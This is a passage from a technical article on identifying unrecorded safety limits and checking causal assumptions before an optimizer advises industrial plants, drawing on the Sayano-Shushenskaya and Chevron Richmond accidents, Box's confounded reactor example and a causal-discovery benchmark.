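where $c$ is the speed of a pressure wave in the water, $\Delta V$ is the change in the water's speed (both in metres per second) and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Over the 49 square metres of the cover, that makes an upward force of about 38,000 tonnes. All 80 studs in perfect condition would have broken at about 23,000. Hamill calls his analysis speculative and treats the force as an upper limit.

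Hamill calculated that the water would separate if the gates took less than about six seconds to close fully. Engineering New Zealand gives 10 to 15 seconds as a typical closing time. Hamill could not find a published record of the actual setting, but he suspects that someone had shortened the closing time to help the plant follow demand.

Eight days after the accident, the head of Rostekhnadzor denied the theory of a hydraulic impact (Interfax, *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP*, 2009). Representatives of the plant's owner, RusHydro, rejected it again in 2015. Donald Erpenbeck, another hydropower engineer, argued in 2010 that other parts of the system should have prevented such a fast closure. In a talk that Engineering New Zealand published in 2022, he still considered stud fatigue the root cause, but listed water hammer and electrical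 faults among the possible triggers. According to Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes*, the official report blames additional varying loads that acted on the machine, but doesn't establish their source. The fractured studs are strong evidence of fatigue, but it is still uncertain what finally lifted the turbine.

People drawing up a list of limits don't have to settle this dispute, because it is easy to write down the limits that follow from both explanations. The plant needed a limit on vibration and on time spent in the rough band if the official explanation is right, and a minimum closing time for the gates if Hamill is right. A team that studied only the vibration would have missed the closing time.

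### Chevron Richmond: cheaper oil and a thinning pipe

On 6 August 2012, an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle under a pipe that carried hot light gas oil, a liquid similar to diesel. The pipe was leaking about 40 drops a minute, and staff decided this did not justify a shutdown. Inspectors told them that thickness measurements as recent as two months earlier showed the line would last until 2016. Firefighters stripped off insulation to find the hole, and the leak grew. Managers then decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours, but a vapour cloud soon engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. Everyone escaped, six of them with minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks. These details come from CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

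Sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in the oil react with hot steel, had thinned the pipe. More sulfur and higher temperatures both speed up this corrosion, and both had increased. The sulfur content of the refinery's crude oil rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012 as it bought more foreign crude, according to CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013). Refineries have a strong reason to buy such crude, because crude can account for up to 90% of operating costs and the cheaper kinds often contain more sulfur. The temperature at which the gas oil left the column also rose, from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002.

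| Period | Share of original wall lost near the rupture | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 2002 | About 33% | 1.3% |
| 2002 to 2012 | A further 57% | 5.7% |

Chevron reviewed each new crude before using it, but these reviews covered general operating issues and left out sulfidation corrosion. Nobody reviewed the cumulative rise in sulfur or adjusted the corrosion monitoring to match. The blended feed stayed within the unit's design limit for total sulfur throughout. In 1991 the refinery had also retired equipment that removed from this stream hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, without reviewing the effect on the pipe.

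Chevron measured the thickness of the line, but its regular measuring points were on the elbows. The straight piece that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow just upstream had 0.16%. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. Accurate measurements at the elbows could therefore miss thinning elsewhere in the line. An inspector measured the straight piece in 2002, found that it had lost a third of its wall thickness, and recommended an upgrade. The refinery never entered the piece in its inspection database, and nobody measured it again.

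A recommender that chose crude blends and column temperatures could easily have repeated this history. Each cheaper crude would have saved money and met the limit on total sulfur. By 2002 the plant records would also have shown sulfur rising for 18 years with no recorded harm, because they did not include the loss of metal.

### Starting from deviations

The usual method for finding such hazards in advance is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant one section at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "more temperature" in a given pipe, for example, they ask what could cause it, what it would do, what safeguards exist and what should change. The routine is tedious, but it makes people consider combinations they would otherwise overlook.

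Chevron's team had done a study of this type on the crude unit in 2009. The team considered a leak or rupture in the line that later burst, but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. CSB found that Chevron's teams identified such damage only if a member happened to know about it, and that they rarely asked corrosion experts for help. The 2009 team also listed general safeguards, such as effective maintenance and inspection, without checking whether they worked. The same problem occurred at the Anacortes refinery, where Shell, the previous owner, listed general safeguards against hydrogen attack in 1996. Tesoro's updates in 2001 and 2006 did not change that analysis.

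HAZOP can also miss hazards that a recommender creates, because its guide words describe departures from intended operation and a recommender makes most of its changes inside the normal range. A temperature that is harmless for a day may ruin a pipe over three years, and two ordinary settings may be dangerous together. A team studying a recommender should therefore add guide words for the ways an optimizer differs from an operator, such as "for longer", "more often", "both at once" and "always at the limit". Applying "more often" to the load on Unit 2 would have led the team to ask how many times a night the turbine could safely cross its rough band.

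Before the recommender gives any advice, engineers can also run it on a year of past conditions and collect the proposals furthest from normal practice. The team then studies each one as a deviation.

### Starting from the damage

In a damage-mechanism review, specialists ask what could weaken each piece of equipment, given its material, contents and temperature. API publishes a catalogue of damage mechanisms common in refineries. After the Richmond fire, the CSB urged Chevron to carry out these reviews at all its US refineries.

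A review can miss a hazard if the specialists assume the wrong operating conditions. Shell and Tesoro reviewed corrosion periodically at Anacortes but missed hydrogen attack in the exchangers because they relied mainly on design figures. For a recommender, even accurate figures for present operation are not enough, because the system is meant to change how the plant runs. The specialists need to study the extremes the optimizer is allowed to reach, such as the hottest permitted temperature together with the highest permitted sulfur.

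Refineries record the results as integrity operating windows. API Recommended Practice 584 (2021) defines these as limits on process variables that can affect equipment integrity if the plant operates outside them for a set period. The document does not list every limit, so each plant has to work out its own. AIChE and the trade site Inspenet describe the categories as follows.

| Type of limit | What it is for | Usual response |
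|---|---|---|
| Critical | Conditions that can cause rapid damage, such as acidic water at the top of a crude-oil column | Often an alarm |
| Standard | Conditions that cause faster or unexpected damage if they last for a specified time | Varies |
| Informational | Long-term prediction and control of equipment condition | Specialists follow the trend |

Many of these limits involve time, which a simple rule such as $x \le c$ does not cover. To limit how long a temperature stays high, engineers can write

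$$\int_{t-W}^{t} \mathbf{1}[x(s) > c]\, ds \;\le\; T.$$

The left side is the number of hours, out of the last $W$, when the reading $x$ was above $c$, and the rule caps it at $T$. For example, a plant might allow 10 hours above 600 degrees in any 30 days. The software has to keep a running total, because the current reading does not show how much of the allowance is left. A similar count could limit how often a turbine crosses its rough band.

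Engineers also have to choose which limit to give the optimizer. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) divides operation into coloured zones. In the green zone, equipment should reach its full design life. In the yellow zone, conditions could shorten that life without posing an immediate safety risk. Operators may drift into the yellow zone occasionally, but an optimizer will stay there for years if that is more profitable. If engineers enter only the critical limit, the optimizer can still run the plant in the yellow zone, so the edge of the green zone is usually the better limit.

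### Asking operators and searching old records

Incident records show which limits plants have already crossed, and the team should search beyond its own plant's files. In January 2007 another low-silicon pipe in the Richmond crude unit failed from sulfidation corrosion, and the fire injured a worker. Chevron upgraded only that piece of pipe. In November 2009 the same type of corrosion destroyed a pipe at the Silver Eagle refinery in Utah while the plant was temporarily running hotter than normal. The explosion damaged more than 100 homes. For each incident, the team should identify which quantity passed its safe limit and ask whether the recommender could move it in the same direction. The search should also include minor incidents. At Anacortes the exchangers leaked so often during startup that managers did not always investigate why.

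Interviews can uncover limits that never caused an incident because someone was careful to stay within them. Operators may find it easier to judge a particular situation than to write a list, like the cooling-plant managers, who eventually listed 59 limits on settings and 24 on readings. An interviewer should therefore bring real proposals from the optimizer and ask whether the operator would accept them and what the operator would check first. Maintenance crews are also worth asking, because they know which parts wear out sooner than they should.

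When an operator says that the plant never runs a setting above a certain value, the interviewer should ask what the other settings were when the trouble occurred. In the earlier example with two settings, the hidden limit was $2a + b \le 14$, and the pipe once shook when $a$ went above 5. Suppose $b$ was 4 that day. The operator remembers the limit on $a$ correctly, but it applies only to that value of $b$. If the engineers write down $a \le 5$ and leave $b$ free, the optimizer chooses (5, 5), where the stress is 15.

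Past overrides also give clues to unrecorded limits. Engineers can search the plant records for set-point changes that someone soon reversed, recommendations that operators rejected, and periods when they switched an automatic mode off. Many of the reasons will be trivial, but if operators on different shifts keep reversing a change at about the same pressure, they may be respecting a limit that nobody has written down. Disabled alarms need the same attention because each was set at a limit that someone once thought worth an alarm.

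No procedure can prove that the resulting list is complete, but comparing two separate searches gives a rough idea of what is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds $n_1$ limits, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ limits appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose a HAZOP finds 30 limits and a damage-mechanism review finds 20, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two teams have found 38 different limits, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every limit is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams read the same drawings and notice the same obvious hazards. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the figure of 12 undiscovered limits is best treated as a minimum.

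### One row of the list

A limit is useful only if someone can check it and knows what to do when the plant crosses it. The example for the Richmond pipe is a complete entry as it might have looked in 2002. Its response times are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Carbon-steel gas-oil line, including every straight piece |
| Damage mechanism | Sulfidation corrosion |
| Quantity that causes failure | Thickness of the thinnest wall, with replacement at 0.14 inch |
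| Proxy readings | Line temperature, continuously, and sulfur content, at every change of crude |
| Limit | 550°F, and no more sulfur than the corrosion estimate assumes |
| Check on the proxy | Measure every piece once, then remeasure the thinnest |
| Owner | The refinery's corrosion engineer |
| Response | Block any recommendation to raise temperature or sulfur at once, return within the limit in 24 hours, and recalculate the pipe's remaining life within a week |

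The thickness and temperature figures come from the recommendation a Chevron inspector wrote after the 2002 measurements. The wall was originally 0.322 inch thick and had lost a third of that. The 0.216 inch left was 0.076 inch more than the thickness at which the refinery discarded pipe. At the average corrosion rate since 1976, about 0.004 inch a year, that 0.076 inch would have lasted more than 18 years. At the average rate of the following decade, about 0.018 inch a year, it would last only four years, which was also the inspector's estimate. An entry that relied on the long-run average would have been badly wrong, so the limit has to apply to temperature and sulfur, which determine the future rate.

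The inspector gave 550°F as the upper limit for carbon steel in this service, a limit that was already documented, but the line was running at 641°F to 650°F. The entry for this limit would therefore have shown a violation on the day someone wrote it.

Temperature and sulfur are only proxies for wall thickness. Both are much the same in an elbow as in the straight piece next to it, but differences in silicon content can make one corrode many times faster, so somebody has to measure every piece at least once. How quickly the engineer must respond depends on how fast the damage occurs. At 0.018 inch a year, a pipe loses less than a thousandth of an inch in a week, so the engineer can take a week to recalculate. Acidic water at the top of a crude column can do serious harm much sooner, so it needs a faster response.

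The owner of a limit in a recommender, such as a corrosion engineer, should be able to tighten it without first persuading the people who planned to profit from the looser limit. In the ten years before the fire, Chevron staff who understood sulfidation recommended more inspection or better steel for this line at least six times, and management did not carry out those recommendations.

### Choosing a remedy for each missing limit

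Once a team has identified an unmeasured limit, it can install a sensor, estimate the quantity from other readings, put a fixed bound on a set point, or remove that set point from the optimizer's control. The right choice depends on how fast the damage develops, how well anyone understands it, and how much money optimizing the set point can save.

A sensor is the best remedy if it can go where the damage is worst and give a warning in time. In 2007 Chevron installed continuous monitoring probes on part of the gas-oil line, but not on the part containing the piece that burst. Inspection can find hydrogen attack only after damage has happened, and may still miss it. The Sayano-Shushenskaya plant had vibration readings but no automatic shutdown that used them, which should have been far cheaper to add than a new sensor.

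An estimate can replace a sensor if other readings largely determine the missing quantity. CSB estimated the temperatures in Tesoro's exchangers this way after the accident, and a similar model could have run while the plant was operating. An optimizer that relies on such an estimate needs a margin for error, as in the cooling-plant trial. Engineers should set it by comparing the estimate with some real measurements, perhaps from temporary thermometers. The trial based its margin on how much several models disagreed, but that would be unreliable here because the models may all be built on the same wrong assumption about where the deposits lie.

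A fixed bound on a set point needs neither a sensor nor a model, so it is inexpensive and hard to break, but it doesn't change as the plant ages. In the two-setting example, the bound $a \le 4$ leads the optimizer to (4, 6), the best safe point, where the stress equals the pipe's limit of 14. If corrosion later lowers that limit to 13, the point becomes unsafe. Adding the bound $b \le 5$ would move the optimizer to (4, 5), which is safe but is also where the operators ran the plant before they had a recommender. A bound has to allow for the worst condition the plant may reach before the next inspection, and that can use up most of the expected savings.

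Leaving a setting to the operators instead of the optimizer makes sense when nobody can say which values are harmful, or when the possible savings are small. This protects the equipment only if the settings the optimizer still controls do not affect it. For example, if operators hold $a$ at 4, the optimizer can still raise the stress by raising $b$. The measured limit of 10 on $a + b$ happens to stop $b$ at 6. If the plant bought bigger pumps and raised that limit to 12, the optimizer would choose $b = 8$, and the stress would reach 16.

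The three accidents call for different combinations of these remedies.

| Missing protection | Suitable remedy | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration of Unit 2 | Shut the unit down automatically on high vibration, and keep it out of load-following until repaired | A separate minimum for the closing time of the gates |
| Hydrogen attack at Anacortes | High-chromium steel, and until then a temperature bound well below the Nelson curve | Thermometers or an estimate to show the actual temperature |
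| Wall loss at Richmond | High-chromium steel, and until then bounds on temperature and sulfur | Straight pieces with little silicon, which corrode faster |

For both refineries, CSB preferred better steel to more inspection because better steel reduces the hazard itself. It is expensive, but an optimizer can help work out what it is worth. In the two-setting example, a pipe that could safely bear a stress of 20 would make the optimizer's original choice of (10, 0) safe. Earnings would rise from 76 to 100, and the plant could compare the extra 24 with the price of the pipe.

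## Checking whether plant records show cause and effect

A good list of limits keeps a recommender away from known dangers, but within those limits it chooses settings by their predicted effects, which it learned from records of what operators did. The statistician George Box explained in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966) why such records can mislead. A model fitted to data from routine operation can predict very well how a process will behave if operators keep running it as before, and still be wrong about what will happen if they change it.

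### Frothing, pressure and an unseen impurity

Box's example is a chemical reactor whose raw material sometimes contains an unmeasured impurity. The impurity lowers the yield and makes the liquid froth. When operators see froth, they raise the pressure to suppress it. Pressure has no effect on yield, but a plot of the two shows lower yield at higher pressure.

In an illustrative example, half of all batches are impure. Pure batches yield 80 on average and impure ones 70. Froth appears in 90% of impure batches and 10% of pure ones, and operators use high pressure in every batch with froth and in no others.

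| Out of 1,000 batches | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Impure (average yield 70) | 450 | 50 |
| Pure (average yield 80) | 50 | 450 |
| Average yield | 71 | 79 |

These averages are fine for forecasting. A scheduler who sees a batch running at high pressure can expect a yield of about 71, as long as the operators keep choosing pressure the same way. A recommender that treats the 8-point gap as the effect of pressure will advise low pressure for every batch and predict that the average yield will rise from 75 to 79. But half the batches will still be impure, so the average will stay at 75, and the plant will lose its foam control in 500 of every 1,000 batches. Foam can carry liquid into vent pipes and relief valves that engineers sized for gas.

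Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because a million batches would only make the two averages, 71 and 79, more precise. Thirty years later, Box (1996) warned again in *Quality Quandaries* that a regression on such data may be useful for predicting future values but totally misleading about causes.

### Causal graphs and adjustment

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from every cause to whatever it directly affects. For the reactor it contains this path:

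$$\text{pressure} \leftarrow \text{froth} \leftarrow \text{impurity} \rightarrow \text{yield}$$

A back-door path connects the setting to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the setting. It can make the two move together even if the setting has no effect on the outcome, which is confounding. An analyst can block the path by comparing only batches with the same value of a variable along it, unless the arrows on both sides point into that variable. In that case, holding the variable fixed can open the path instead.

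The back-door criterion states which variables are enough. A set of variables $Z$ qualifies if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the setting affects. The average outcome of setting the pressure to $p$, whatever the operators would have done, is then

$$E[Y \mid do(p)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid p, z]\,P(z).$$

With impurity as $Z$, the formula gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75 for both high and low pressure, so the predicted gain disappears.

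The ban on variables that the setting affects is easy to break by accident. Suppose the plant logs froth only at the end of each batch. By then, high pressure has suppressed most of it, and the only batches still frothing are impure ones at low pressure. For simplicity, assume that all 50 impure low-pressure batches are still frothing. An analyst who compares only froth-free batches would find 71 at high pressure and 80 at low. Leaving out those 50 batches has increased the false effect from 8 points to 9.

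Adjustment also needs overlap. For every value of $Z$ that occurs, the records must contain each setting under comparison:

$$0 < P(p \mid z) < 1.$$

The reactor meets this condition for impurity, since 50 impure batches ran at low pressure. If other causes make the yield vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the adjusted estimate from 1,000 batches is accurate to within about 1 point either way. If operators had used high pressure in 99% of impure batches and 1% of pure ones, each comparison would depend on only five batches run at the less common pressure, and the margin of error would be about 3 points. If they had used high pressure in every impure batch and no pure ones, nobody could separate the effect of pressure from that of impurity.

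Adjusting for early froth would also work in principle, since froth lies on the same path, and froth is much easier to record. But these operators always raised the pressure when they saw froth and never otherwise, so there are no frothing batches at low pressure to compare with those at high pressure. To answer the yield question, the team needs measurements of the impurity itself. If the plant has kept samples of old raw material, a laboratory may still be able to measure the impurity in them.

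### When a controller hides a cause

Automatic control can make a strong cause look harmless. The teaching exercise *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house whose owner sets the cooling each morning to cancel the effect of the weather. If $X$ is the outside temperature, $C$ the cooling and $Y$ the inside temperature, then

$$C = a + bX + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X - C + \varepsilon_2,$$

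where $\varepsilon_1$ is the owner's sloppiness in setting the cooling and $\varepsilon_2$ is random fluctuation. Keeping the average inside temperature at $y_0$ in all weathers requires $b = 1$ and $a = -y_0$. Substituting these gives

$$Y = y_0 - \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The outside temperature has cancelled out. It heats the house directly, but the records show no association between the two.

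Cooling also appears to have almost no effect. Suppose the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the owner's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. A regression of $Y$ on $C$ alone then gives a slope of −1/26, or about −0.04, when the true effect is −1. A recommender using that slope would predict that removing 5 degrees' worth of cooling warms the house by 0.2 of a degree, when it would actually warm by 5. Such an error could be disastrous on a reactor that makes its own heat.

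If the records include the weather, a regression on both $X$ and $C$ gives the correct effects, 1 and −1, provided that control is imperfect. Only the owner's errors change the cooling independently of the weather. Under perfect control, cooling would vary exactly with the weather, and no regression could separate their effects.

Plants have many disturbances that nobody records, and then feedback can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose each unit of steam heats a vessel by 2 degrees, and the controller cuts the steam by 3 units for every degree above the set point:

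$$y = 2u + d, \qquad u = -3y + r.$$

Here $y$ is the temperature's deviation from its set point, $u$ is the change in steam, $d$ is an unrecorded disturbance, and $r$ is any change made for outside reasons. If nobody makes such changes, $r$ is zero and every row of the records satisfies $y = -u/3$, so more steam goes with a lower temperature. The regression has recovered the inverse of the controller's rule and gives no information about the vessel. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to process analytics, warns of such sign changes and cites a known example from distillation control.

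Outside changes repair the estimate if they are large enough. In this example the regression slope is

$$\frac{2\sigma_r^2 - 3\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_r^2 + 9\sigma_d^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the variances of the outside changes and the disturbance. If the two are equal, the slope is −0.1. If the outside changes have 100 times the variance, it is 1.8, close to the true 2. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) reports the same pattern for models of electrical load, where the bias tends to be small if outside disturbances are strong compared with internal ones.

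According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), fitting a model directly to inputs and outputs measured under feedback can give an incorrect model of the plant, even with infinite data, if the assumed noise model is wrong. If engineers also record $r$ separately, they can divide the temperature's response to $r$ by the steam's response to $r$, which gives exactly 2 in this example, however large the disturbance. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) reviews this approach, called joint input-output identification, along with direct and indirect approaches. These methods matter most at plants where switching the controller off for a test would be too dangerous or expensive.

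### Settings that never vary

The better a plant holds a variable steady, the less its records show about that variable. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) notes that the vast majority of data from large processes come from one or a few routine operating points, and that better control has greatly reduced the variation. An article in Quality Digest similarly notes that a cause that cannot vary creates no variation in the product.

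Suppose that each degree of reactor temperature changes the yield by 2 points, but controllers hold the temperature nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degree. Other causes make the yield vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Temperature then accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in yield. After 1,000 batches, the standard error of its estimated effect is about 1.6 points per degree, so the estimate could easily come out at zero. Software that ranks variables by importance would put temperature near the bottom, although a change of 5 degrees would move the yield by 10 points.

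An engineer who assumes that ranking shows which settings matter may let the optimizer move temperature freely, even though the tight control may be an old precaution. In the cooling-plant trial, fixed rules in the old controller similarly caused the networks to ignore the settings. Before dropping a setting as unimportant, the team should check how far it moved in the records and, if it moved little, find out why.

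### Dangers that operators prevented

Operators' precautions can keep a hazard out of the records, as they did with the shaking pipe. Suppose that a frothing batch left at low pressure would overflow one time in ten. The records contain 500 low-pressure batches and no overflow. When there are no events in $n$ trials, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate is probably below $3/n$, which here is 0.6%. But that limit doesn't apply to frothing batches, because none of the 500 frothed. The recommender would move the other 500 batches, which did froth, to low pressure, and about 50 of them would overflow.

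Measuring the impurity doesn't reveal this danger, even though it settles the question about yield. The 50 impure batches that ran at low pressure were the ones that happened not to froth. The relevant path for an overflow is different:

$$\text{pressure} \leftarrow \text{froth} \rightarrow \text{overflow}$$

To block that path, the analyst has to adjust for froth, but froth fails the overlap condition. So an analyst can use these records to estimate the effect on yield correctly but can't use them to estimate the effect on overflow. A team needs to draw a graph for each serious harm as well as for the quantity it wants to improve. Where overlap fails for a harm, the team has to get its evidence from physical knowledge, other plants or a careful test.

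### Drawing the graph with the operators

The checks should start with the people who chose the settings, because later calculations depend on knowing their reasons. For each setting that the optimizer may change, an engineer can ask what makes operators change it, what they look at or listen for, and what else they adjust at the same time. The team draws each answer as an arrow into that setting on a causal diagram, then asks which of those reasons also affect the yield or the equipment, and whether the records contain them. At Box's reactor, these questions would quickly expose the problem, because operators changed the setting when the reactor frothed.

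In a study at its Antwerp site, the chemical company BASF (2018) tried statistics first. Four methods all ranked the same conversion figure first but ordered the rest differently, though each placed another conversion or production figure second. Such figures mostly describe how well a run went, so they can predict yield even if an operator can't set them. The engineers then interviewed plant managers, operators and technology experts at length and made a shortlist of suspected causes.

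Interviews can't guarantee a complete graph, since an operator may respond to something without noticing it. Adding more recorded variables doesn't guarantee one either. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) demonstrates this with a highly unlikely hypothesis about drug use, which data from a large, respected survey appeared to prove even after adjustment for more than 20 confounders. The article concludes that it is in general impossible to know whether an analysis has identified every confounder.

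### Physics, and tests that have already happened

Next the team compares the direction, size and delay of the model's predicted responses with known physics, as the developers of the cooling-plant system did before deploying a new model. The team immediately rejects a model that predicts steam will cool a vessel.

Another useful check is to test the model on an effect that cannot exist. Reactor pressure can't change the density of the raw material, which was measured before the batch began. If the same analysis finds that it does, something connected with the raw material is influencing the choice of pressure. Both checks can expose a bad model, but passing them proves little. A chemist might find it plausible that high pressure slightly lowers the yield, in which case the false effect in Box's example would pass.

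The archive may already contain tests of cause and effect, some of them unplanned. *Data Quality Over Quantity* suggests searching the historian for the times when advanced control was switched on, and the same search shows when it was off. Old commissioning reports may describe step tests, in which engineers deliberately moved a setting and watched the response. Equipment faults are also useful if they moved a setting for reasons unrelated to the batch.

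Suppose the reactor's compressor failed for two weeks and all 40 batches ran at low pressure, whether or not they frothed. The recommender's model predicts an average yield of 79 for those batches. If pressure has no effect, the average should be about 75, with a standard error of 1.1, so 40 batches can be enough to tell which is right. The logbook should also show whether any batch overflowed and what the operators did about the froth.

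That standard error assumes 40 independent batches. Box warned in a 1996 article that dependence between errors can be disastrous for this kind of analysis. If the raw material arrives in large shipments and the 40 batches used only two of them, the fortnight provides closer to two independent observations than 40. The team should check how many shipments the batches used.

### How strong an unseen cause must be

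If no recorded test exists, the team can still calculate what it would take for the advice to be wrong. Suppose an unseen condition costs $\gamma$ points of yield and is present in a share $q_1$ of high-pressure batches and $q_0$ of low-pressure ones. It creates a false gap of

$$\gamma\,(q_1 - q_0).$$

To explain the whole 8-point gap at the reactor, this product has to equal 8.

| Share of high-pressure batches with the condition | Share of low-pressure batches | Yield it must cost |
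|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 points |
| 75% | 25% | 16 points |
| 60% | 40% | 40 points |

The engineers can now discuss whether a specific unnoticed condition is plausible. One that causes a 40-point loss is hard to believe, but one that causes a 10-point loss and prompts operators to raise the pressure is entirely possible, so the advice is fragile. If the gap had been 30 points, even a condition present in every high-pressure batch and no low-pressure batch would have to cause a 30-point loss to explain it, and somebody would probably have noticed that.

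Medical researchers have used such calculations for decades. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Regression Results to Unmeasured Confounders in Observational Studies* (Lin, Psaty and Kronmal, 1998) showed how to correct a published estimate and its confidence interval for an assumed unseen cause, without reanalysing the data. The unseen cause may be a category or a normally distributed quantity. The method covers yes-or-no outcomes and survival times, which resemble a plant's data on how long its pumps or tubes last.

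Engineers may find it easier to estimate how much variation an unseen cause could explain. Knaeble and Hughes (2025), in *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, turn such judgments into confounding intervals, which are ranges for an effect that allow for unmeasured variables. For one omitted cause in a linear regression, the size of the bias is

$$\frac{\sigma_{Y\cdot P}}{\sigma_P}\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_P^2}{1-R_P^2}}.$$

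Here $R_P^2$ is the share of the variation in pressure that the unseen cause explains, and $R_Y^2$ is the share it explains of the variation in yield that remains after accounting for pressure. The standard deviations of pressure and of the remaining variation in yield are $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_{Y\cdot P}$. At the reactor, with pressure coded as 0 or 1, $\sigma_P = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{Y\cdot P} = 5.8$. Impurity has $R_P^2 = 0.64$ and $R_Y^2 = 0.265$, so the formula gives a bias of about 8 points, which is the whole false effect.

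But the plant's engineers don't know about the impurity. Suppose they judge that no unseen cause could explain more than 30% of the variation in pressure or 20% of the remaining variation in yield. The largest possible bias is then 3.4 points, and low pressure still appears to raise the yield by at least 4.6 points. The calculation is correct, but the 30% limit was too low, so the range misses the true value of zero. A bound can show that advice is fragile, but a finding that advice is robust depends on the engineers correctly judging how strong an unseen cause could be.

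### Learning methods that allow for hidden causes

Some learning methods build these bounds into the optimizer. The engineer specifies the strongest hidden cause to allow for, and the program recommends a change from the operators' practice only if it would improve results under every hidden cause up to that strength. It would still recommend low pressure at the reactor if the bias were capped at 3.4 points, but would keep the operators' practice if the cap were 8 or more. Keeping existing practice is a sensible default at a plant that has run safely, but the engineer has to choose the cap using judgment because it can't be determined from the records.

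Other methods use an outside influence on the setting, known as an instrument. Suppose compressor faults raise the share of low-pressure batches from 50% to 90% and the average yield stays at 75. The estimated effect of low pressure is the change in yield divided by the change in the share, which is 0/0.4, or 0. If low pressure added 8 points, the average would have risen by 3.2. The method works only if the faults affect yield through pressure alone. If a failing compressor also disturbed the mixing, the estimate would be unreliable.

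A plant may instead have an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause. Suppose this is a supplier's purity test that is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for its result shrinks the false effect only from 8 points to about 6.7, because the test still puts many batches in the wrong group. With two such tests whose errors are unrelated, a program can in principle estimate how unreliable each one is and correct for the remaining false effect. The correction fails if the same laboratory makes the same mistake in both tests.

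Like any model learned only from records, none of these methods can estimate an effect on something that nobody measured, such as corrosion.

### A benchmark with known answers

The methods described so far start from a graph that people have drawn, while causal discovery programs try to work out the graph from the data. These programs are difficult to judge on real plants because nobody knows the full graph, so *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, November 2026) provides 1,190 simulated batch plants, 10 for each of 119 configurations.

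Most of the generated plants have 20 recorded variables and 200 batches, each 512 time steps long. A program has to find the variables that directly affect a target such as product quality. Each plant has an average of 2.6 direct causes among many misleading candidates. Some misleading candidates affect the target only through other variables, some share a hidden cause with a direct cause, and some are downstream readings that respond to the target. Settings in the generator control how strong the misleading links are and add complications such as sensor errors, automatic control and operators who react to the target.

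Ziletti tested eight methods. Lagged correlation measures how closely a variable moves with the target, allowing for delays. Granger causality tests whether a variable's past improves a forecast of the target. PC and PCMCI+ test whether a variable is still associated with the target when others are held fixed. DoubleML estimates each variable's effect after using machine learning to remove the influence of the rest. The other three fit models of how the variables generate one another.

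The hardest group of plants combines a faint signal, strong confounding and causes that act only in pairs. These plants are similar to three public datasets from industrial processes on two measures of difficulty, so scores on this group are probably more relevant to a real plant than scores on the easier groups.

| Method | First choice is a direct cause, all plants | First choice is a direct cause, combined difficulties | Share of selected variables that are direct causes, all plants | Selects nothing, combined difficulties |
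|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 13% | 13% | – |
| Correlation | 64% | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| Granger causality | 79% | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| VARLiNGAM | 66% | 12% | 30% | 10% |
| DYNOTEARS | 28% | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| PC | 25% | 13% | 30% | 0% |
| PCMCI+ | 78% | 41% | 69% | 31% |
| SpaceTime | 63% | 41% | 74% | 13% |
| DoubleML | 67% | 19% | 72% | 67% |

Every method picked a direct cause first on fewer than half of the hardest plants, and correlation did barely better than chance there. Across all plants, correlation chose a downstream reading first 33% of the time, so an engineer following it would adjust something that only responds to the product. An empty list is a much safer failure than a wrong one because it leaves the plant unchanged. By that standard, DoubleML's 67% looks better than its first choices suggest.

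Individual difficulties affected the methods differently. When errors made up half the variance of every sensor reading, the share of PCMCI+'s selections that were direct causes fell from 79% to 47%, for the same reason that a poor purity test leaves most of the false effect in place. With 25 batches instead of 200, its first choice was correct for 7 of 10 plants instead of all 10. Automatic control and operator reactions worsened the results only slightly, but the benchmark makes both easier to handle than they can be at a real plant. When the controller is on, the disturbance it cancels is no longer a candidate, so no method has to solve the thermostat problem. The simulated operators react to the target, which is in the records.

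Ziletti also designed the plants so that any hidden variable that affects the recorded ones affects the target only through the target's direct causes. Box's impurity doesn't fit this design, because it influences the operators' choice of pressure and also lowers the yield directly. Ziletti leaves this structure out, noting that adjusting for recorded variables cannot separate the causes in it. The scores therefore come from an easier problem than the one at the reactor. These programs are useful for suggesting arrows that the operators forgot, but a team should check each suggestion before an optimizer relies on it. The programs also return mostly lists and rankings, while an optimizer needs the size of each effect.

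### When routine records are enough

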